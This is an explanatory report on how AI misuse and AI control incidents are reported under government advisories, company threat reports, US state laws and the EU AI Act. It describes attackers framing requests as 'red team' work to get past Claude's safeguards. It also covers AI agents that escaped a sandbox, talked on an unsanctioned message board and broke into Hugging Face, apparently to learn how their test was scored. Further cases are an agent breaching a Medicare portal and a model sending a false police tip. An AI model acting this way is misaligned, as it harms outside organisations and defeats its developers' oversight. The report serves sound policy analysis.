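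Some of this information was lost as the advisory spread. The AI Incident Database reproduces the text but refers readers to the original for the technical data. On 28 July, SSSCIP, the state agency to which CERT-UA belongs, published a shorter English statement, *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). It mentions a language model without naming Qwen or Hugging Face, so staff at an AI company who read only this version would not know whose service the attackers had used. Neither the advisory nor the statement gives the number of victims or mentions a warning to Hugging Face.

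CERT-UA linked the activity with "a moderate level of confidence" to APT28, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the Ukrainian team did not explain its reasons. The targets fit a Russian intelligence service, but they would fit other Russian groups too. Google later attributed the program to APT28 without stating a level of confidence. This gives the attribution some support because Google has its own sources, but its report doesn't describe its evidence either. Readers can check that LAMEHUG contacted a model by examining the program, but they have to trust the two organisations about who the attackers were.

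### Four kinds of government output

The LAMEHUG advisory is an original finding, because a government team examined evidence of an attack and published something new. Governments also pass on companies' findings, give general security advice, and publish syntheses of what others have found. All of these can help defenders, but only original findings add cases that nobody else has reported.

On 13 February 2026, Thailand's national CERT, ThaiCERT, relayed Google's findings in a notice titled *Google Reports Hackers Using Gemini to Develop Malware and Conduct End-to-End Cyberattacks*. According to the notice, state-backed groups used Gemini for research, phishing and programming. It also mentions HonestCue, a malicious program that obtains code from the model. The notice cites an article on the news site BleepingComputer as its source and contains no indicators. It is not a separate discovery,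 but a notice like this can reach organisations that would never read Google's report.

General guidance may describe no cases. The US National Security Agency's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene*, published in September 2026, warns that spies and criminals increasingly use AI to speed up and expand their attacks. It recommends measures such as keeping an inventory of the network, installing updates and requiring a second proof of identity at login. The agency says it checked these measures against AI-generated attack plans and weaknesses found by AI, which is more than most such guides offer. But the main text describes no particular attack, so readers cannot tell how much of the warning is based on incidents the agency investigated.

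*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) is an example of a synthesis. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and studies for Congress, released it on 20 November. GAO staff reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people in government, industry and universities, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. The summary gives two examples of attacks that used AI and credits both to "industry reporting". Several of the experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and one of the report's 16 policy options is to improve the sharing of threat information.

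GAO understandably used industry examples, since companies had described the attacks in detail, but a synthesis of such examples cannot correct for what companies leave out. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) found no widely accepted framework for evaluating AI-enabled cyber capabilities or tracking how they develop, so there is also no agreed measure to use instead of examples.

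### The company reports behind GAO's examples

GAO's summary does not name its sources, but the details suggest that the February example came from a report by AWS and the June example from one by the security company Sophos. Both reports contain information that an AI company could not have learned from its own accounts.

AWS investigated a Russian-speaking criminal or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Firewalls control the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. These had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second check of identity, so the attacker did not need to exploit an unknown flaw. The attacker used AI to help write the tools, plan the attacks and organise stolen data. Amazon's analysts concluded that one person or a very small group had done work that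 would normally take a team of developers.

The open server also showed the limits of the AI's help. The AI's plans contained technically accurate commands, but the attacker could not adapt when a victim's network differed from the plan. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against updated or well-configured systems. In one case the attacker gave an AI service a complete map of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked how to get further. At that point the AI company had information about an ongoing break-in that the victim may not have had. AWS found that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services, but it does not name them or say whether it notified them.

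Staff at that AI company might have found the request with the map, but not the requests to the other service, the number of devices or the notes on what failed. Those notes are especially valuable because they help distinguish what AI can describe from what a criminal can achieve with it.

Sophos found its case when its product, which watches computers for suspicious behaviour, reported malicious files on an unusual machine that had appeared in a customer's account. Sophos's *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes how analysts followed the files to a laboratory for testing whether malicious programs could get past security products. The attacker had set up separate virtual computers, one with Sophos's product, one with its competitor CrowdStrike's and one with neither, for comparison. Several AI agents worked there, and one that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 set the rules for the others.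 The attacker called the project a "red team" framework, a term for authorised attacks that test a client's defences. Sophos thinks this label was probably a way around Claude's safeguards.

The agents built nearly 80 modules to test more than 70 techniques. They first reported many failures and later almost complete success, but Sophos found that the documented results did not necessarily support the claimed success. The analysts could not explain the discrepancy. An AI company that saw only the agents' reports might have concluded that the attacker had defeated several leading security products. Sophos was in a better position to judge because one of the products was its own, but it also had a commercial reason to doubt the attacker's success.

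| | AWS, February 2026 | Sophos, June 2026 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the evidence | The attacker's open server | A machine running the company's product, and a code repository | Activity in the company's own accounts |
| AI services | At least two, unnamed | Claude Opus 4.5, through the programming tool Cursor | Claude Code |
| Known damage | More than 600 devices | No count, but a link to ransomware and data theft | A handful of confirmed break-ins among roughly 30 targets |
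| Limits of the AI's work | The attacker could not adapt the plans | Claimed successes that the results did not fully support | Exaggerated findings and passwords that did not work |
| Attacker | Russian-speaking, probably after money | Unnamed, with many scripts in Russian | Chinese state-sponsored group |
| Technical data for defenders | Two server addresses with dates | Names of detections in the company's product | No indicators |

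The two security companies' reports differ in how useful they are to other defenders. AWS published two server addresses and the dates its analysts first and last saw them in use. The last date was 18 February, two days before the report appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026), so any organisation could search its records for very recent activity. However, AWS warns that the attacker relied on freely available tools that legitimate security testers also use, so finding one on a network is weak evidence of an attack. Sophos lists the names its product uses when it detects the malicious files, which mainly helps people who have the product.

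GAO's short summaries leave out some of the detail. GAO says the February attacker compromised "several devices", but AWS counted over 600. The June summary describes AI agents that found, tested and reported on attack techniques, next to a passage on AI that carries out attacks "with minimal human input". Yet Sophos states in its report's subtitle that "humans drove the workflow", and its analysts found that AI played a limited part in developing the malicious programs. A member of Congress who read only the summary would probably underestimate the scale of the first case and overestimate the independence of the AI in the second.

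GAO may have relied partly on press coverage. Its title for the June case closely resembles Help Net Security's 2 June headline, *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Threat Actors Leverage AI to Develop Automated Malware Testing Platform* (2026) reported the same findings three days later. It said the alerts came from "compromised endpoints", meaning victims' computers, whereas Sophos had described one odd machine that seems to have belonged to the attacker.

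AI companies have evidence of misuse that security companies lack. Google reports that an Iranian state-backed group revealed the address of its control server and an encryption key when it asked Gemini for help with a script. This helped Google disrupt the group's campaign. A security company might have needed weeks of work on a victim's network to find the same address, or might never have found it.

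Security companies also rely on evidence from AI companies. Verizon's 2025 data breach report credited "the AI platforms themselves" for its evidence that criminals use generative AI, as TechInformed notes. Anthropic contributed some results from its study of banned accounts to the 2026 edition, according to Guru and colleagues. Readers who see the same finding from Anthropic and in Verizon's report may think two investigators reached it independently, when the evidence comes from Anthropic's records alone.

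### Why incident forms seldom ask about AI

National CERTs could gather their own evidence if they asked every victim about AI. On its *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting* page, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) encourages organisations to report cyberattacks and warns that AI can make attacks faster and easier. However, its reporting forms may yield little information about AI.

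A CISA form from January 2021 begins with the federal government's legal definition of an incident as an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or security rules. The definition covers what happened to the system, not the attacker's tools, so the invented phishing case in the hotel would count as the same incident whether a chatbot or a person had written the email.

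In January 2025, CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) announced a new form for reporting incidents. The agency's draft, the *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, asks in detail about the consequences of an attack, with five levels of harm to public health and safety and a list of 16 critical sectors of the economy. But neither the titles of its 18 sections nor its first 12 questions mention AI. The eighth question asks for the type of incident, with answers such as malware, hacking and social engineering (deceiving people). A phishing email written by AI would fall under social engineering, like any other phishing email.

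A victim could still mention AI in the written summary or in the description of the attacker's techniques. But the form uses the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue for those techniques, and the catalogue has no category for an agent that runs several stages of an attack. Free text is also hard to count. If the same criminal attacked three organisations, one might write "AI-generated email", another "ChatGPT phishing", and the third might not mention AI.

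Part of the explanation is that reporting forms need to be short. CISA's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions* summarises the three public comments received in the first round of consultation on the form. One asked for fewer and less detailed questions, and CISA partly agreed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2024) likewise recommends a small core of questions for everyone, followed by others that depend on the type of incident. People who fill in these forms may be trying to get a hospital's computers working again, and every extra question takes time away from that work.

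But CISA was willing to add questions. In response to another comment, it proposed one about how well prepared the victim had been, with four possible answers from "unprepared" to "well prepared". It also agreed to ask about additional kinds of network records. None of the three comments concerned AI, so CISA did not reject a question about it in this consultation.

The more serious difficulty is that victims rarely know whether an attacker used AI. CERT-UA had to analyze the LAMEHUG malware to find that it used an AI model, and AWS learned about the AI-written plans only because a criminal had failed to protect a server. A hotel manager on the first day after a break-in has neither kind of evidence. If the form only asked whether the attacker had used AI, careful respondents would choose "unknown", while others might answer "yes" because an email was unusually well written. The total would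 then depend on respondents' guesses as much as on how often attackers used AI.

The draft form lets organisations send a supplemental report after the first one, which would be a better time to ask. It also lets a security company report on a victim's behalf. By the time of the supplemental report, someone may have examined the malicious program and could say whether it contained a prompt, a key or only suspicious-looking code.

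## What the law requires to be reported

CISA's form and the threat reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish are all voluntary. Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are recent. As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found such requirements for general-purpose AI only in China and the European Union. California enacted one that September, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The American laws cover only extreme events, so they usually don't require a company to tell anyone when it discovers a customer using its model to spy or steal.

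| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
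| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
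| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only the largest models reach this scale. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same threshold. Under these laws, a company that only hosts someone else's model has no reporting duty, nor does the developer of a smaller model, regardless of how many criminals use it.

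Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, a term that all three laws define identically, as Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). There are four kinds:

- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
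- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

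The human oversight condition excludes most misuse, because a person normally directs it. If a gang used a model to steal $2 billion and directed the work from day to day, the loss would exceed the threshold, but the theft would probably fall outside the definition. The injury condition is just as restrictive. If a spy agency stole a model's weights and ran its own copy for years, the developer would not have to report the theft unless someone was hurt.

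California gives developers 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. In New York, the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026). The engrossed Illinois bill, which preceded the signed act, uses only the reasonable-belief test. The starting point matters when an investigation takes weeks. A developer in California could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until its staff established what the model did, whereas in New York the 72 hours could begin while staff were still investigating.

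When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, developers in all three states have a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Using a chatbot to plan the poisoning of a relative also creates an imminent risk of death, but the deadline doesn't apply because none of the four definitions of a critical safety incident covers the case.

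The reports can be brief. A developer gives the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and also indicates in the states' reporting systems whether the event involved internal use of the model. The laws do not require server addresses, account details or a description of the attacker's methods. Even if a state office passed such a report to a national CERT, it might contain little that would help other victims.

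The public will learn even less, because the reports are exempt from public-records laws and the state offices will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due a year later and Illinois's by January 2029. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

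Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so a victim or a security company could alert a state office to an event that a developer had missed or concealed. The offices must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public. Every frontier developer has to report, but the fines apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them.

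New York originally had a broader trigger for reporting, but a change in 2026 removed the words most likely to cover misuse. The earlier wording, preserved in Counsel Stack's *§ 1420. Definitions*, included unauthorised use of a frontier model and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. The event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm did not have to occur. A state-backed group's use of a model to attack government networks, against the AI company's rules, might have met that test. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, bringing key definitions into line with California's.

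### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

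Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their providers must report incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under that timetable, Article 73 has almost nothing to cover until December 2027. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, according to the law firm Freshfields, so it does not settle questions about Article 55.

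Both articles rely on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
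- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper adds that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague. Still, the definition is more favourable to misuse reporting than the American one, because it does not require 50 victims or $1 billion in damage, and "indirectly" could cover cases in which a criminal uses the AI system to cause the harm. But one of the outcomes has to occur, so a failed attack does not count, however dangerous.

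The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". The companies that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They also promise updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Companies that have not signed must still report under Article 55, but these deadlines do not apply to them.

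A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than any of the three states can demand for one violation.

### Cybersecurity laws and China's rule on users

Older laws on reporting cyberattacks can also cover AI misuse, but they require the victim to report. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health must report significant incidents. They must send an early warning to a national CERT or another authority within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Whether an incident is significant depends on the damage or disruption, not on whether the attacker used AI. In the invented phishing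 case, the hotel, the dental practice and the driving school would probably not have to report, because they would be too small or in the wrong sector.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives critical infrastructure companies 72 hours to report a substantial attack and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These duties take effect only once CISA issues a final rule. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline to complete it.

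China's deadlines are much shorter. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report larger cybersecurity incidents, and most other network operators have had four.

China also comes closest to requiring companies to report misuse itself. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a provider discovers that a user is breaking the law with its service, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report the violation to the authorities. The user's conduct triggers the duty, whether or not it led to a disaster or the model malfunctioned. The drawback is that the duty covers everything Chinese law forbids, including some political speech, so a company may have to report dissidents as well as fraudsters.

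### The US federal position

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits, as Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November 2026. The main federal law against hacking is hard to apply because prosecutors have to prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. In its Accord on Super Intelligence, released in late September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of controls and audits.

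The three states would let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if the state had designated the federal rule as equivalent or stricter. New York would still require developers to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities received it.

In October 2026, the federal standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls the advanced systems it covers "super intelligence" (SI). It defines an SI control incident as an occurrence in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.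 The definition applies during development, evaluation and use, whether or not anyone outside the organisation is affected. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without causing one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. This leaves out most misuse. When a spy tells an agent to search a ministry's network for passwords, the agent is following instructions, whether the spy counts as its operator or as an adversarial source. A footnote applies the same reasoning to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and to models with a deliberately planted hidden behaviour.

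Some cases could involve both misuse and a control incident. For example, a criminal might tell an agent to break into one company, and the agent might then attack that company's supplier without being asked. The attack on the supplier might count as a control incident, but the attack the criminal ordered would not. An AI company would have to read the agent's records closely to tell the two attacks apart.

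The agencies explain that they drew the line here because a control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, the information or computer system in danger. Engineers trying to keep agents within their limits also need different evidence from police looking for a thief. But because of this distinction, an AI company could follow all ten practices without reporting any criminal customers to the government.

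### Four cases under three definitions

The table applies the definitions to four cases. The espionage case is the campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which people still made the important decisions. In the fraud case, which is invented, a gang uses a chatbot to write letters and steals $40 million from thousands of pensioners. In the biological case, also invented, a user asks for help making a virus more infectious, the model refuses, and the company bans the account.

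| Case | Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | Serious incident (EU) | Control incident (US practices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State espionage | No: no known harm near the threshold, and the attack did not lack "meaningful human oversight" | Possibly: stolen personal data might infringe "fundamental rights", but spying need not cause "irreversible disruption" | No: the attackers instructed the model |
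| Large fraud | No: the loss is below $1 billion, and people directed the theft | Probably, if the loss is "serious harm to property" to which the chatbot "indirectly" led | No: the gang instructed the model |
| Blocked biological request | No: the law requires "harm resulting from" the risk | No: the request never "leads to" death or serious harm | No: the agent took no uninstructed action |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Disputed: it depends on "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed: it depends on the meaning of "serious harm" and on an exemption for testing | Yes: the agents took "significant uninstructed actions" |

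The state laws name expert-level help with a biological weapon as a catastrophic risk but, strangely, require a report only after the harm occurs. In the biological case, even if the model had helped instead of refusing, the developer would have had nothing to report until people fell ill. A state office could not investigate every refusal, but the laws do not distinguish a vague question from a determined attempt by someone with a laboratory.

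Fraud incidents are hard to count because one scheme can have many victims. The American threshold applies to a single incident, so a scheme that stole $1 billion might not reach it if each victim's loss were a separate incident. The same problem could arise in the EU, where a €3,000 loss might be serious for one victim but trivial for another. The EU's test also depends on victims' losses, which an AI company often cannot see.

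### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI researchers were testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to Arnold and Llerena, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. The researchers had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

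Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the agents' records and reported in August, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. Early accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's, had said the aim was to steal the answers. METR also found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

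Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was a control incident, not misuse. It is still the best test of the reporting laws so far, because the facts are unusually well known and an outside company was harmed.

#### Why California did not require a report

According to GovAI, California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require either physical injury or harm on a scale that did not occur. That left the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena tested the break-in against each part of that definition.

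They were uncertain whether the agents had used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but they might simply have tried every available way to complete the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they had done. METR's later discovery of the message board strengthens the case that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, but it does not prove deception, since agents can use a forbidden channel without trying to conceal it.

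Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in arguably fell outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the incident demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents had shown considerable skill, but the financial damage was limited and nobody was injured, so connecting this event to one with 50 victims or $1 billion in losses took a long chain of reasoning.

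Their main objection is that SB 53 requires the developer to decide whether an event qualifies for reporting before the event has been investigated. Whether a model deceived its developer, and whether the event points to a greater risk, may be clear only after someone has examined the sandbox, the instructions and the agents' records. A report is supposed to help the authorities obtain that information. The developer also has an interest in deciding that the event does not qualify.

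On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. According to the state's own officials, however, OpenAI had not been required to report the attack to the state.

#### The dispute in the EU

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the break-in, but this does not show that the law required it to, because companies can also report out of caution. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) questions whether the report was required. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was, although similar incidents in future may not be reportable.

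Part of the dispute is whether the attack did enough harm to count as a serious incident. Fischer and Presta point out that it killed or injured nobody, and arguably did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. On that reading, it does not count. The Commission's non-binding guidelines support the opposite view, because they treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code of Practice also lists serious cybersecurity breaches, so OpenAI, as a signatory, had a stronger reason to report than the Act's definition alone provides.

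The other part concerns the unreleased model, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site, argues that this is a structural gap, because the duties for general-purpose models begin only when a company places a model on the market. According to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how that applies to a model that escapes a closed test and attacks real systems. If OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, the exemption is also a weaker defence for that model, since the duty would then have applied to at least one of the two models.

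The AI Office has acted without waiting for an answer. In late August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that it had sent requests for information to AI providers, more than 30 of them according to 虎嗅网. In October, Euronews reported that requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned the Hugging Face break-in and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, reports that the Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Fischer and Presta describe the step as the opening of an investigation. It is not a finding that either company broke the law.

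OpenAI has not treated every such event the same way. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. According to Euractiv, the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident has to be before it must be reported, so the lack of a report does not by itself prove a violation.

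GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation, even after a formal report, so METR could examine the Hugging Face case only because OpenAI allowed it to.

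## How long reports take to reach those who need them

Most legal deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred. The activity can begin long before that, so a company can meet its deadline and still warn victims months too late.

### Five moments and the delays between them

Measuring how long a report takes, and where the delays occur, requires five dates: when the misuse began, when someone detected it, when it stopped, when victims or authorities learned of it, and when the public did.

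- The detection delay runs from the start of the activity to its detection.
- The stopping delay runs from detection until the activity ends, for example because a company bans the accounts.
- The notification delay runs from detection to the first warning to a victim or an authority.
- The publication delay runs from the end of the activity to the first public account of it.

A victim's total wait is the detection delay plus the notification delay. It excludes the stopping delay because a company can warn victims while an attack is still going on.

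Suppose the criminal in the invented phishing case opens the chatbot account on a Monday. A classifier flags the account on Thursday. On Friday the criminal sends the emails and the AI company bans the account, and the following Wednesday the company alerts the national CERT. The detection delay is three days, the stopping delay one day and the notification delay six days. The hotel's money disappears ten days after the emails, so if the CERT passes on the warning at once, the hotel has about five days to change its passwords. A threat report that the company publishes four months later is too late to help the hotel, though it can help other AI companies recognise the method.

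Some attacks leave much less time. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, who turned one stolen developer credential into full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. No reporting rule could have saved that victim, but the same cluster of criminals also broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A warning could still have helped those customers by prompting them to change their passwords and watch for extortion attempts. Similarly, the criminals used the stolen AI key for about three weeks, and a warning in the first week would have let its owner cancel it and prevent about two weeks of attacks.

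### The dates in misuse reports

Few published accounts of misuse contain all five dates. In the table, a dash marks a moment without a clear public date.

| Case and reporter | Began | Detected | Stopped | Victims or authorities told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, Anthropic | – | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | Over the same ten days | 13 November 2025 |
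| Platform for virus researchers, Anthropic | – | May 2026 | – | – | 10 September 2026 |
| Russian espionage (GTG-20006), Anthropic | – | – | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | – | 10 September 2026 |
| Cambodian fraud network, OpenAI | – | – | – | – | 31 July 2026 |
| Attack program built with AI, Google | – | – | – | Software maker told, no date | 11 May 2026 |
| FortiGate break-ins, AWS | 11 January 2026 | – | Last seen 18 February 2026 | – | 20 February 2026 |
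| LAMEHUG, CERT-UA | – | 10 July 2025 | – | 17 July 2025, through the advisory | 17 July 2025 |

CERT-UA and AWS appear to have published much faster than Anthropic, which took about two months from detecting the Chinese espionage campaign to disclosing it. One reason is that a CERT warns victims by publishing an advisory, whereas an AI company can warn them privately and publish later. Another is that CERT-UA and AWS each wrote about a single case, while Anthropic's September 2026 report collects 44, so publication of the cases that ended first was delayed until the rest could be included.

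The fast reporters may also have been slower than they seem. CERT-UA gave no start date for LAMEHUG, which could have been stealing documents for weeks before 10 July. AWS gave dates for the attacker's activity but not for its own discovery of the open server. Its analysts may have found the server in January and watched it for a month before publishing, or found it on 17 February and published very quickly.

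The publication delay for Anthropic's September report can be worked out only as a range, because the company gives only the months that the report covers. The report came out on 10 September 2026, so the delay would be 10 days for an operation stopped on 31 August and 283 days, a little over nine months, for one stopped on 1 December 2025. If the disruptions were spread evenly over the period, the average delay would be just under five months, but the report gives no evidence that they were. The upper limit is also uncertain, because the report describes the period inconsistently. Its introduction refers to work over "the past eight months", which would put the earliest disruptions in January, and its section on hacking mentions the past six months before dating the cases from December.

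These figures measure how long the public waited. Anthropic may have privately warned authorities and industry partners within hours of a ban. Some information about the Russian operation also became public earlier. The group hijacked hotel guests' internet connections to deliver malicious programs, and Microsoft described this method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. A hotel chain that read Microsoft's account could protect its guests two months before Anthropic described the rest of the operation in September.

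### Three control incidents with public dates

Outsiders rarely learn when an AI company first noticed a criminal customer. They know more about the timing of several recent control incidents, because police, politicians and journalists pressed the companies for dates. Nobody misused a model in these incidents, but information still had to get from the AI company's records to the people affected, as it does in misuse cases.

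#### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, an Anthropic model being tested sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department through a website about unsolved murders. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic disclosed the incident publicly on 9 October. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of their time, but they criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

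Almost all of that delay came before detection. The police heard about the tip within about two weeks of Anthropic's staff learning of it. Even if a law had required notice on the day of discovery, the department would have remained uninformed through August and most of September. Better monitoring during the test would have shortened the delay more than a tighter deadline.

#### The Australian Medicare portal

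OpenAI's case in Australia has the fullest public timeline of any AI incident, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the events. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

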